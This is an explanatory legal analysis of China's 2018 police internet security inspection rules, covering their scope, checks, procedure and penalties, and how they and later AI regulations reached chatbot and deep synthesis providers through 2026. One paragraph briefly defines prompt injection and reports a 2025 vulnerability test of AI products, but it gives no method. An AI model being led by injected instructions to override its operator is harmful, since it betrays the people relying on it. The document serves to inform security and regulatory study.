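# China's 2018 police rules on internet security inspections and how they reached AI providers

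## What the 2018 Provisions were and whom they covered

The Provisions on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Organs (公安机关互联网安全监督检查规定; the 2018 Provisions) were the rules under which Chinese police inspected internet companies. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police ministry, issued them as Order No. 151, and they took effect on 1 November 2018. Their 29 articles covered which companies police could inspect, what officers could look for, how an inspection ran and which penalties could follow. The MPS repealed them on 1 October 2026, when its new Measures took effect, according to USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), a notice from a trade body for American technology companies in China.

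The rules took about half a year to go from public draft to publication. *Ministry of Public Security, Provisions on Monitoring Inspections of Internet Security* (Mok, 2018) dates the draft for public comment to 4 April 2018. A ministry meeting passed the final version on 5 September, and the minister, Zhao Kezhi, signed it on 15 September, according to the promulgation notice in DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). That page, from a translation project at Stanford, includes the full Chinese text below an unedited English version. The ministry published the rules on its website on 30 September, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2018).

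### The police, the regulator and the law

Chinese law uses the term "public security organs" for the police at every level, from the MPS down to county bureaus. Inside the bureaus, cybersecurity protection departments, commonly called the internet police, carried out the inspections.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is separate from the police and is the lead regulator of online content, data and AI services. Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law, translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), makes the CAC responsible for planning and coordinating cybersecurity work. The police and the telecommunications authorities supervise "within the scope of their responsibilities", but the article does not specify how those responsibilities are divided.

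Most of the duties that police checked come from the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed in November 2016 and which took effect on 1 June 2017. The law applies to "network operators", which include almost any organisation running a network. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the law's first amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment renumbered some articles, including the one on multi-level protection, which moved from 21 to 23, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* shows. The article numbers below are the original ones, to which the 2018 Provisions referred.

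The 2018 Provisions were a departmental rule, which ranks low among Chinese legal texts. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) classifies them this way in *关于起草《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*, its drafting note for the replacement rules. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make laws. Below these are administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, makes "in accordance with the Constitution and laws" (Article 72, in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Departmental rules rank lower again. Ministries and commissions issue them, and they are binding, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains.

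The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients in *Ministry of Public Security issued rules on supervision and inspection internet security* (2018) that the ministry could not use a rule of such low rank to create penalties beyond those in national laws. The penalty articles therefore referred back to the Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Terrorism Law.

### Why the police wanted a written procedure

Police were already carrying out inspections before the 2018 Provisions. Baker McKenzie describes local police as among the most active enforcers of the Cybersecurity Law from June 2017 onward, and says they were aggressive in some cases. The police relied on the People's Police Law and on MPS rules that predated the Cybersecurity Law. In some provinces and cities, they made network operators go through security certification under a 2007 version of the grading rules, because the ministry had only a draft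 of the new version. In some cities, they also investigated big data companies over how they handled and shared personal information.

A Chinese lawyer cited by the Library of Congress saw "not much new in the regulation". Article 6 of the People's Police Law already gave police the duty to supervise the protection of computer information systems, and they had long made similar inspections on that basis. Inside Privacy (2018), a blog by lawyers at Covington, also judged that the ministry was codifying existing practice.

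The police lacked an up-to-date rule of their own that tied this practice to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Baker McKenzie's analysis, this gap constrained the MPS's enforcement powers, and the unclear division of work among the MPS, the CAC and the industry ministry threatened to weaken enforcement further. The 2018 Provisions gave local police a common list of targets, checks and steps, but no article divided responsibilities between the police and the CAC. Article 6 came closest to doing so, by requiring police who found a network risk that could harm national security, public security or social order to notify the authorities and organisations concerned.

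Companies also had an interest in a written procedure, but the draft disappointed some of them. The European Chamber, a business group for European companies in China, objected in its *Comments on the Provisions on the Safety Supervision and Inspection of Internet* (2018) that the MPS had left important terms undefined and had provided no procedural rules, no clear legal consequences and no way to appeal an inspection record. The final text still had no definitions.

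### Whom the police could inspect

Under Article 2, police could inspect how internet service providers and network-using units carried out the cybersecurity duties in "laws and administrative regulations". A network-using unit (联网使用单位) is an organisation that uses a connected network, whether or not it sells internet services. The April draft had also covered duties from departmental rules, but the ministry removed those words. On a plain reading, then, the 2018 Provisions did not let police inspect compliance with a duty that existed only in a ministry's own rule. This matters for AI services because the main Chinese rules written for them are departmental rules. However, Article 10 had officers judge compliance by "relevant State regulations and standards", so they could still use lower-ranking texts to assess whether an organisation had met a duty that a law had created in general terms.

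The ministry's draft limited inspections to police at the prefecture-city level and above. Article 3 of the final version extended them to county-level police, which allowed many more bureaus to inspect. District police in the four cities directly under the central government count as county-level, according to Baker McKenzie. Higher-level police had to guide and supervise the levels below.

Article 8 set out which police bureau had jurisdiction. An internet service provider came under the police where the body operating the service was located, and a network-using unit came under the police where the body managing its network was located. An individual who ran a service could come under the police where they usually lived. The draft would also have had a shared superior settle disputes between bureaus, but the ministry left that rule out of the final text.

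Article 9 listed four classes of service:

1. internet access, data centres, content distribution (networks of servers that deliver copies of a site's material from close to the user) and domain names;
2. internet information services, the legal category for websites, apps and other services that supply information to users online;
3. internet access for the public;
4. "other internet services".

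The second class was broad. A company that used a server on China's public network to offer a service generally had to make at least a non-commercial filing under the rules on internet information services. Baker McKenzie reasoned that the Provisions technically covered any holder of such a filing, which would include a manufacturer with only a company website. The scope of the fourth class was unclear. Baker McKenzie could not tell whether it included connected devices or connected cars, and Inside Privacy concluded that local police had broad discretion to decide.

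It is less clear whether the 2018 Provisions covered network-using units. Article 2 named them, but every item in Article 9 describes a service that somebody provides. Baker McKenzie inferred that a company going online only for its own internal business seemed to fall outside the Provisions. The police could still inspect such a company under the ministry's 2005 rules on technical protection measures and under the grading scheme described below. The Library of Congress lists internet cafés among the businesses open to inspection, but Article 28 left commercial internet venues to separate regulations.

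### Who came first

The 2018 Provisions set no inspection timetable. Police chose targets based on security needs and known risks, but Article 9 required them to focus on certain companies.

One such group was anyone who had been running a listed service for less than one year (未满一年). The Chinese refers to new services, though the awkward English translation could suggest a company that had let its service lapse. The draft had also covered established companies that had changed the type or content of their service within the past year, but the ministry dropped this.

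Police also had to focus on companies where a cybersecurity incident, an offence or a crime had occurred within the previous two years. The text did not require the company to be at fault, so a company that had been hacked could be included.

The list also included companies that the police had already penalised for neglecting their cybersecurity duties. Baker McKenzie noted that the ministry had set no date for removing these companies from the list.

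### The seven general checks

Article 10 contained the core of an inspection, which applied whatever the company's line of service. A company had to be able to show:

1. That it had filed with the police as a network-using unit and had reported basic details of its access provider and users, including later changes. Inside Privacy trace this filing duty to rules of 1997 on international network connections.
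2. That it had written security management rules and operating procedures, followed them, and put a named person in charge of cybersecurity.
3. That it had technical means to record and keep users' registration details and their online logs. The Cybersecurity Law set a minimum of six months for network logs.
4. That it had technical defences against viruses, attacks and intrusions.
5. That its public information services, such as an open website or app, had safeguards against content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The Cybersecurity Law's own list of prohibited material runs from incitement to subversion and separatism to obscenity and false information that disrupts economic or social order.
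6. That it had given police the technical support and assistance the law required when they were protecting national security, preventing or investigating terrorism, or investigating crimes. The English translation has "cybersecurity" where the Chinese has "national security" (国家安全), which is a good deal wider. The final text did not spell out what support meant; the April draft had mentioned technical interfaces and decryption in terrorism cases.
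7. That it had met its duties under the multi-level protection scheme.

The multi-level protection scheme (网络安全等级保护) is China's system for grading networks by how seriously damage to them would harm national security, social order or economic interests. Higher grades carry heavier duties. Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law made the scheme compulsory for all network operators and set minimum duties common to all of them: internal rules and a responsible person, defences against attack, monitoring and logs, and measures such as data classification, backup and encryption.

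Much of the seventh check therefore repeated the second, third and fourth. It added the duties specific to each grade, so a company needed documents showing how it had graded its systems, whether it had filed the grade with the police, and what it had done about weaknesses found in testing. Before 2018, police already inspected operators separately under this scheme, every year for grade-three systems and every six months for grade four. The scheme remained a priority afterwards, and in July 2020 central ministries and state enterprises received instructions for carrying it out, which appear in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020).

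The seventh item in the Chinese text covers multi-level protection "and other such duties" (等义务), a phrase that the English translation omits. The draft had ended with an eighth item on other duties in laws and regulations, which the ministry probably folded into the seventh. If so, police could also check statutory duties that the list does not name. Privacy compliance, for example, had no item of its own, although police could penalise illegal collection or sale of personal information that they found during an inspection.

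### Checks by type of service

Under Article 11, police made further checks depending on which services a company provided. A company that offered several kinds of service had to satisfy the checks for each.

| Service | What the company had to show |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Records of network addresses, their allocation and their use |
| Data centre | Records of customers who housed their own servers there, or rented servers or virtual space |
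| Domain names | Records of applications and changes; action against unlawful domain names |
| Internet information | Controls on what users post; action against prohibited material already published or sent; records of that action |
| Content distribution | Records matching the distribution network to the sources of the content |
| Public internet access | Technical security measures that meet national standards |

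Most of these duties involve keeping records that police could use to trace an address, a rented server or a copied file back to a customer. Information services faced more demanding requirements. Under Article 10 they had to show that they had safeguards against prohibited content, and under Article 11 they also had to show that they dealt with any that got through.

### Special inspections during major events

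Article 12 allowed, but did not require, police to carry out additional checks during "national major cybersecurity defence tasks". Baker McKenzie gives the annual session of the National People's Congress as an example. These checks applied only to providers and network-using units connected to the task.

Such a company had to produce a work plan for the period that clearly divided responsibilities and named a security manager. It also had to show that it had assessed its risks and fixed the weaknesses it found. Officers could ask for its emergency plan and for evidence that staff had rehearsed it and that the emergency equipment was complete and working. The Cybersecurity Law already required every network operator to have an emergency plan, so the police were testing readiness. They could also check whether the company had taken any other protective measures that the law required for the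 occasion, and whether it had reported its preparations to them as instructed. The April draft had not included the reporting item.

The same checks applied to key targets that the authorities wanted to protect from terrorist attack (防范恐怖袭击的重点目标). The English version translates this as inspections mainly meant to prevent terrorism, but the Chinese refers to the places and organisations being protected. The wording did not limit checks on these targets to the period of an event.

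## How an inspection ran, from notice to penalty

Article 13 of the 2018 Provisions let police inspect a company either by visiting its premises or by testing its network from outside. Most of the procedure, set out in Articles 13 to 20 of the text on DigiChina, concerned visits.

### A visit to the premises

At least two police officers had to attend. Article 14 required them to show their police cards and a written inspection notice from a public security organ at county level or above. They did not have to send the notice in advance, so a company might learn of the inspection only when officers arrived. Inside Privacy and Reed Smith's *China’s new cybersecurity inspection regulation* (2018) both interpret the rules as allowing unannounced visits.

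Once inside, officers could take four measures under Article 15:

1. enter business premises, computer rooms and workplaces;
2. require the person in charge, or the cybersecurity manager, to explain the matters under inspection;
3. read and copy information related to those matters;
4. look at how the company's technical protections were working.

The April 2018 draft, which DigiChina also translates, had a longer and looser list of measures. It would have let officers enter any other place they needed to for the inspection and "obtain" information (a rough translation of 调取) rather than only copy it. A fifth measure would have let them use "inspection tools" on site or remotely. The ministry dropped the extra places and the tools, and changed "obtain" to "copy". However, Article 17 still let police bring in outside technicians, so the final rules did not clearly forbid tools during a visit.

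Officers then had to write a record of the visit and sign it together with the company's person in charge or cybersecurity manager. A representative who disagreed with the record could explain why. Inside Privacy wrote that the representative still had to sign, while Morgan Lewis (2018), another American firm, told clients that the representative could refuse. Article 18 fits the second reading better, since the only consequence of refusing was that officers noted it in the record. No article required police to leave the company a copy.

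If officers found a security risk, Article 19 required them to urge and guide the company to remove it. If they found a violation that was minor or had caused no harm, they had to order the company to correct it by a deadline, though the Provisions did not set its length. A company that finished early could apply in writing for a re-inspection. Police had three working days from the application or the end of the deadline to re-inspect, and three more after the re-inspection to report the result. The draft had required police to check on corrections but had set no time limit for doing so.

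### Testing a network from outside

Article 16 allowed police to use remote testing (远程检测) only to find out whether a company's network had security vulnerabilities. On a plain reading, they could not use it to check a company's logs or content controls. The draft would also have covered "other such" security risks. The Chinese term means testing or detection, though DigiChina translates it as "remote monitoring", which suggests continuous surveillance.

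Before a test, police had to tell the company when it would happen and what it would cover, or publish those details. The draft had not required them to do either in advance. Inside Privacy and Morgan Lewis mention only notice to the company, but the option to publish matters because a company could easily miss a public announcement. The test could not disrupt or damage the normal operation of the network. At least two officers signed the record, and the company had no part in it.

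Police could hire cybersecurity firms to help with visits and remote tests. Article 17 required a firm to have suitable technical ability and to keep what it learned confidential, and police had to supervise it strictly. Its technicians signed the inspection record alongside the officers. The draft would have limited this work to firms authorised by police at provincial level or above. The final rules dropped that condition, so the bureau carrying out the inspection could judge whether a firm was competent.

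### Penalties

Articles 21 to 24 of the rules matched each violation to an article of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. The amounts below are in yuan and come from DigiChina's translation of that law.

| Violation | Article of the Provisions | Article of the Cybersecurity Law | Fine on the company | Fine on responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security rules or no responsible person; no defences against attack; no user records or logs | 21(1)–(3) | 59 | 10,000–100,000 | 5,000–50,000 |
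| Serving users who have not given their real identity | 21(4) | 61 | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Failing to stop or delete prohibited content, or to keep records of it | 21(5) | 68 | 100,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Ignoring an official demand to remove such content | 21(5) | 69(1) | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Refusing technical support to police | 21(6) | 69(3) | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
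| Stealing, selling or illegally sharing personal information | 22 | 64 | 1–10 times the illegal gains, or up to 1,000,000 if there were none | None listed |
| Installing malicious programs | 23 | 60(1) | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Refusing or obstructing an inspection | 24 | 69(2) | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |

For most of these violations, police first had to order a correction, often with a warning. They could fine the company only if it refused or if the case was serious or had caused harm, depending on the article. The exception was offences involving personal information, for which police could fine a company at once. A company that breached the real-identity or content rules could also lose its website or its business licence.

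Beijing's police bureau published a scale for applying the penalties in Article 59. It put failure to protect a network in the lowest of three classes of social harm and set three penalty levels: a warning, a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, and a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. The amended Cybersecurity Law, as China National Radio quoted it in November 2026, allows a fine of up to 50,000 yuan for the same failure even if the operator has not first refused to correct it.

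Under the 2016 law, a company could be fined five times as much for refusing an inspection as for failing one because it lacked basic defences. Morgan Lewis put the fine for refusal at about $7,200 to $72,000 and noted that police would first order the company to cooperate.

The list of penalties did not quite match the list of checks. Article 21 had no penalty for failing to file with the police as a network-using unit, which was the first of the general checks. But it penalised services that failed to verify users' identities, although identity verification was not among the general checks.

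Police applied the Anti-Terrorism Law's harsher penalties when a breach of the identity, content or technical-support duties also violated that law, or when a company refused to cooperate with counter-terrorism work. According to Inside Privacy's summary, these penalties included five to 15 days' detention for individuals in some serious cases. Under Article 27, police could also impose public-order penalties where a company's conduct broke public-order law, and crimes would lead to prosecution.

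### What critics said about police access

Recorded Future, an American security company, wrote in *China’s New Cybersecurity Measures Allow State Police to Remotely Access Company Systems* (2019) that police could inspect any company with five or more connected computers, and that their powers ostensibly included remote penetration testing of almost any business in China.

The Provisions contain no five-computer threshold. Recorded Future took the number from a web page of the internet police in Yunnan province, which defined a network-using unit as one with a fixed internet address or at least five connected computers. Later accounts omitted the Yunnan source and changed "five or more" to "more than five". *What To Know About China's New Cybersecurity Inspections* (Kelly, 2019) attributed the threshold to the Provisions. IAPP's *Report sheds light on the risk posed by China's Cybersecurity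 Law*, a digest from an association of privacy professionals, attributed it to the Cybersecurity Law.

The 2018 Provisions do not use the term "penetration test". A vulnerability scan looks for weaknesses, whereas a penetration test exploits them to see how far an attacker could get. Article 16 authorised police to look for vulnerabilities but did not specify how. Police could have read it as permitting only scans, or as also permitting a careful break-in to find vulnerabilities, provided that it disrupted nothing. Only the 2026 Measures name penetration testing, which they reserve for police at prefecture-city level and above, according to the Ministry of Public Security.

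Recorded Future also suggested that a remote inspection might include installing backdoors (hidden ways into a system), but neither Article 15 nor Article 16 allowed officers to install anything on a company's systems. The report claimed that the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, would attend inspections. This seems to be a translation error, because Article 14 refers to 人民警察, the ordinary police. SecurityWeek repeated the claim as "armed policemen".

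Recorded Future was partly right that companies might never learn the results of a remote test, because police did not have to give them the record or a full report. However, Article 19 required police to urge and guide a company to fix its weaknesses in both kinds of inspection, and they could hardly do that without describing the weaknesses. The analysts' fear that tests could spread to a company's networks abroad has less support, because most of the inspected duties came from the Cybersecurity Law, which applies to networks in mainland China. But Article 16 did not specify where police had to stop when a Chinese office shared systems with its foreign parent, so Recorded Future's advice to separate the two was sensible.

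The critics had a strong case about copying. Officers could copy only information "related to" the inspection, but inspections covered user registration details, network logs and the handling of prohibited posts, so much of a company's customer data could count as related. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the Provisions gave no guidance on which documents were relevant, and advised companies to keep unrelated confidential files separate. Police had to file the material they collected, but no article set a deadline for deleting it.

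Reed Smith complained more broadly that police had "unchecked discretion" over whom, what and when to inspect, and how to punish violations. This is fair on timing and largely fair on targets, because the class of "other internet services" was open-ended. But it overstates police discretion over penalties, because the Provisions tied the main violations to particular articles of national law, most of which set minimum and maximum fines.

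William Nee of Amnesty International argued in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese authorities can demand any data related cybersecurity* that the ministry had designed the rules partly to carry out censorship directives and support a surveillance state. The rules' text supports his point about censorship at least, since police had to check that companies guarded against prohibited content and could penalise those that failed to remove it.

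Two other gaps received less attention than the supposed penetration tests. The Provisions did not limit how often police could inspect the same company or stop county and city bureaus from inspecting it in turn. The ministry addressed repeat inspections only in the 2026 Measures. A county bureau could also choose the company, issue the notice and send in its own officers without a court warrant or another agency's consent.

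### What the safeguards were worth

Article 5 barred police from leaking, selling or illegally passing on personal information, private matters, trade secrets and state secrets that they learned during an inspection. They could use information from inspections only as needed to maintain cybersecurity. Taken literally, this would have stopped a police bureau from searching a copied customer database for leads in an unrelated fraud case. But the rule was hard to enforce because the Provisions gave companies no way to find out what police did with their data.

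Article 26 provided for disciplinary sanctions against officials who neglected their duties, abused their powers or showed favouritism, and for prosecution if their conduct was criminal. The draft had also named misuse of inspection information as a ground for discipline. The ministry removed that sentence, but Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law still provided for sanctions in such cases.

Outside security firms faced more specific penalties. Article 25 applied if they broke into a company's network, disrupted it or stole data while working for the police. Under Article 63 of the Cybersecurity Law, a firm could then be fined 100,000 to 1,000,000 yuan. An individual could face up to 15 days' detention and a five-year ban from cybersecurity management and key network posts. Stealing or selling personal information carried the fines shown in the table, and a firm that infringed trade secrets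 faced prosecution if the infringement was a crime. Article 25 covered only these contractors, although Reed Smith cited it as the sanction for police breaches of confidentiality.

Reed Smith questioned how the confidentiality rules would work without oversight procedures or a right for companies to sue. Morgan Lewis saw few, if any, remedies for those whose data police had seized. Chinese administrative law lets a company challenge a penalty before a higher authority or in court, but the Provisions added no procedure for contesting the inspection itself or recovering copied data. The safeguards therefore set clear limits on police but gave companies little recourse if a bureau ignored them.

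### Inspections in practice

Local police built the Provisions into their routine checklists. The Shenzhen police bureau, 深圳市公安局 (2026), published standards for inspections for which it picks companies and officers at random. Four of the 25 items deal directly with network security: one each for connected organisations, internet information services, protection against computer viruses, and the security of computer systems. The item on viruses cites Order No. 151.

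Shenzhen's item on connected organisations does not cite the order, but its 18 points repeat Articles 10 to 12 almost word for word, leaving out only the check on internet access providers' address records. The points include the checks that Article 12 reserved for major national events, such as risk assessments and emergency drills, but do not limit all of them to those events. On paper, a company could therefore face some of these checks in an ordinary random inspection.

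It is much harder to tell from national totals how often police used these powers. The ministry announced at a press conference in March 2019 that police had imposed administrative penalties on more than 34,000 internet companies during a ten-month campaign (China Daily, *Crackdown on internet crimes leads to arrests*, 2019). But the campaign began in February 2018, so most of it took place before the Provisions came into force.

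On 17 September 2026, two weeks before the repeal of the 2018 rules, the state news agency Xinhua published the ministry's results for that year's national network protection campaign (新华网, *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理*, 2026). Police and other authorities carried out more than 7,900 checks for network and data security risks and had 38,000 risks and vulnerabilities fixed. Police also handled 38,000 administrative cases against those who neglected their duties on network security, data security or personal information.

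The ministry did not say how many of the checks were inspections under the 2018 Provisions. There were almost five cases for every check, so many cases probably began in some other way, unless single checks covered many companies. The ten sample cases also suggest this. Police attributed only one to an enforcement inspection. That case was against an amusement park in Gansu that admitted visitors only by face recognition. Four others began with tip-offs, mostly from other government departments, and one with a complaint from a member of the public. In the remaining four, the ministry reported only that police had found the problem in the course of their work.

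## How the powers reached generative AI and deep synthesis services, 2022 to 2026

The 2018 Provisions never mention artificial intelligence, but they applied to AI companies that offered internet information services, a category covered by Article 9. A public chatbot or face-swapping app fell into this category because it supplies information to users online. The later rules on deep synthesis use the same category. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes.

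A service that fell under Article 9 was subject to the general checks in Article 10 and the extra checks for information services in Article 11. Police could ask a chatbot company for its users' registration details and logs, and could check its defences against attack, its handling of banned content and its record of helping police. Some of the checks did not suit chatbots well, because the ministry had written them with websites in mind. Article 11 covered controls on what users post, whereas a chatbot's text comes from a model and usually reaches one person. It also covered banned material that a service had "published or transmitted", in DigiChina's translation, which is easier to apply to a chatbot's answers. The Provisions did not specify whether the logs a company had to keep included prompts and answers.

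Article 16 allowed remote testing only for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which raised a similar question about whether weaknesses specific to language models counted. One such weakness is prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model instructions that override its operator's. China's national internet emergency centre, which is separate from the police, counts these weaknesses as vulnerabilities. In September 2025 it reported on a test in which 559 security researchers examined 15 AI products from ten companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, according to *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree (2025). If police defined vulnerabilities the same way, Article 16 let them test a chatbot for prompt injection.

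### The AI rules that the police co-issued

From 2022 the MPS put its name to four sets of rules that apply to AI services.

| Rules | In force from | Issued by the MPS with | Clause on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, market regulator | Article 28 |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 10 January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry | Article 21 |
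| Generative AI Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | CAC and five other bodies | Article 19 |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | CAC, industry ministry, broadcasting regulator | None |

The draft algorithm rules named only the CAC as administrator, but the final version added the police, the telecommunications authorities and the market regulator, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 extends the rules beyond recommendation feeds to "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms, so they applied to AI generators nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

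Under Article 28, the CAC works with the police and other departments on security assessments and inspections. The English translation omits inspections from the article's first sentence, but the official text, which the Ministry of Public Security co-signed, includes them (监督检查). Providers must keep network logs, cooperate, and give the "necessary" technical and data support. Where national law sets no penalty, authorities can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches, such as failing to review its algorithms regularly, if the company refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious. These fines don't cover refusing to cooperate with an inspection, which Article 32 leaves to other laws and rules.

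The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定) in November 2022. Under Article 21, the three authorities inspect deep synthesis services "according to their duties" (依据职责). Both the company that runs the service and its "technical supporters", the companies that provide the underlying technology, must cooperate and supply technical and data support. A model developer that sells only to other businesses could therefore face an inspection.

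If the authorities find a relatively large information security risk, Article 21 also lets them require a company to suspend content updates, new registrations or other services until it has fixed the problem. The 2018 Provisions did not give them this power.

The Generative AI Interim Measures (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which the Ministry of Public Security issued with six other bodies in July 2023, contain the most specific inspection clause. Under Article 19, a provider must on request explain the sources, scale and type of its training data, the rules its staff followed in annotating the data, and how its algorithms work (算法机制机理). It must also supply necessary technical and data support. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require companies to manage training data securely but do not require them to explain it.

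The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Article 19 therefore gives police no right to question a laboratory about an unreleased model. The Measures set no fines. Article 21 applies the penalties in national laws and, where those laws set no penalty, allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

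The labelling measures of 2025, which the Ministry of Public Security co-issued, rank lower than the other three. In the official explanation published with the text, the CAC calls them a "normative document" (规范性文件) that fills in details of the earlier rules. They require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Article 13 lists the police among the authorities that deal with violations, but these authorities must act under other laws and rules.

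Two provisions of the labeling measures matter to police work. A company may give a user content without a visible label if it keeps a record, for at least six months, of who received it. Article 12 requires providers to share label information more widely and to support efforts to prevent and combat crime. The English version in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) garbles this clause, so it seems to require support for the crimes.

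### The security assessment rules of November 2018

Police could also reach providers through rules on security assessments that were almost as old as the 2018 Provisions. These rules took effect on 30 November 2018 and cover internet information services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", meaning services that can shape public opinion or move people to act. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates the rules. The listed examples include forums, chat rooms, short videos and mini-apps, and a catch-all covers other channels for public opinion.

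A company must assess itself or hire an assessor when it launches such a service, when new technology greatly changes the service's influence on public opinion, when user numbers grow markedly, or when illegal content has spread despite the company's controls. City-level police can also order an assessment by written notice. The assessment covers, among other things, logs, identity checks, content controls, and whether the company has a working arrangement for supporting police investigations.

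The company then submits its report to both the CAC's local office and the police, and must do so before launching a new service. Police review the report on paper, can order the company to repeat a poor assessment, and can visit if they think it necessary. In principle, they should make these visits jointly with the CAC. If a company refuses to carry out an assessment, the authorities publish a notice that its service poses security risks and inspect it.

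The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Interim Measures both require services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment under "relevant State regulations". In practice, these regulations included the 2018 assessment rules. The CAC cited those rules in September 2025 when it acted against a face-swapping app in Zhejiang.

### Whether the 2018 Provisions covered duties in the AI rules

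Article 2 limited the 2018 Provisions to laws and administrative regulations, and the AI rules rank below both. Article 1 of the labelling measures confirms this by citing the three earlier sets of AI rules as departmental rules.

On a strict reading, the 2018 Provisions supplied only the procedure for inspecting general security duties. Police authority to check whether a company had labelled its images or written proper annotation rules came from the AI rules instead. Police practice may have been looser than this interpretation of the wording.

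The ministry removed the reference to departmental rules from the draft of Article 2, which supports the narrower reading. The assessment rules from the same autumn also support it. They require companies to check their compliance with "laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules, and standards", so Chinese regulators were then using the longer list where they wanted a wider scope. The separate inspection clauses in the AI rules would also have been partly redundant if the 2018 Provisions already covered everything.

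The word "cybersecurity" (网络安全) in Article 2 may have been a second limit. According to Mok (2026), in *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*, the 2026 Measures cover "network security, data security and information security obligations". The ministry replaced one term with three, which suggests that the old term did not clearly include duties about data.

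However, many duties in the AI rules restate national law. The Cybersecurity Law already required identity checks, logs and the removal of banned content, so police could inspect these at AI companies under the 2018 Provisions. Article 10 also let officers judge compliance by lower-ranking texts. An officer could therefore have used the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which require companies to review users' inputs and the generated results, to decide whether a chatbot had adequate safeguards against banned content. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) describes the new Measures as bringing data and algorithms "more explicitly" under police inspection, which implies that police could already inspect some of this.

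In January 2025, the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations took effect, making it harder to tell whether the 2018 Provisions covered training data. Article 19 requires generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data. Because these are administrative regulations, the rank of the AI rules no longer kept that duty outside the 2018 Provisions, although the word "cybersecurity" might still have. The duty to explain where the data came from and how staff annotated them remained only in the Interim Measures.

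The amended Cybersecurity Law made little difference to how the inspection powers applied to AI services. Its new Article 20, quoted in *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026), commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not require companies to do anything that police could check in an inspection.

The distinction would have mattered most if officers arrived with a notice that cited only the 2018 Provisions. Article 15 let them copy information related to the inspection, and a company could have argued that its annotation manual was unrelated. But police who also cited Article 19 of the Interim Measures could have asked the company to explain its annotation rules.

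The strict reading also leaves a procedural gap. Article 11 of the assessment rules requires site visits to follow departmental rules, so the safeguards of the 2018 Provisions applied, such as the two-officer minimum and the written record. The inspection clauses in the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures neither refer to departmental rules nor set a procedure of their own. On paper, a company that had to explain its training data could therefore have had less procedural protection than one undergoing a firewall inspection.

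### A chatbot company in its first year

Suppose a company in Hangzhou opened a text chatbot to the public in March 2025, and local police inspected it that October. The service was less than a year old, so the police had to treat it as a priority. Question-and-answer systems count as both deep synthesis and generative AI, so both sets of rules applied. If the authorities also considered the chatbot able to influence public opinion, the company had to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

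| Instrument | What police could ask the company for |
|---|---|
| 2018 Provisions | Security rules and the name of the person responsible; user registration details and logs; defences against attack; safeguards against banned content and records of its removal; documents on the grading of its network |
| Security assessment rules | The assessment report it submitted before launch; further explanation if the report was unclear; a new assessment if the first was poor |
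| Algorithm recommendation provisions | Network logs; evidence of its algorithm filing and of regular reviews of its models and data |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | Evidence that it verified users' identities, reviewed prompts and answers, and kept its training data secure |
| Generative AI Interim Measures | An explanation of the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work |
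| Labelling measures | No separate power to inspect; police could check labels through the inspection clauses of the other AI rules |

None of these texts expressly let police demand a copy of a model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) or of its whole training set. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires an explanation, which a company could give in a document or a meeting. But it also requires "necessary" data support, and no article defines the word. A bureau could have argued that it needed samples of the data to check the explanation. A demand for the full training set would have been harder to justify, and a demand for the weights would have been even harder.

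The inspection rules also gave police no right to install monitoring software or to receive a continuous feed of conversations. Police could ask for records of banned answers, and could copy some conversations if these counted as logs or as information related to the inspection. The company had a separate legal duty to support criminal investigations.

The police had no express veto over the launch. They received the assessment report beforehand and could order the company to repeat the assessment, but the assessment rules did not require the company to wait for their approval. If the company was also training an unreleased model, officers could inspect the security of the network the model ran on, but Article 19 did not oblige the company to explain the model's training data.

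The company would have lost its first-year priority status in March 2026. Police could still have inspected it after that, and a security incident would have put it back on the priority list for two years.

### Inspections and penalties up to September 2026

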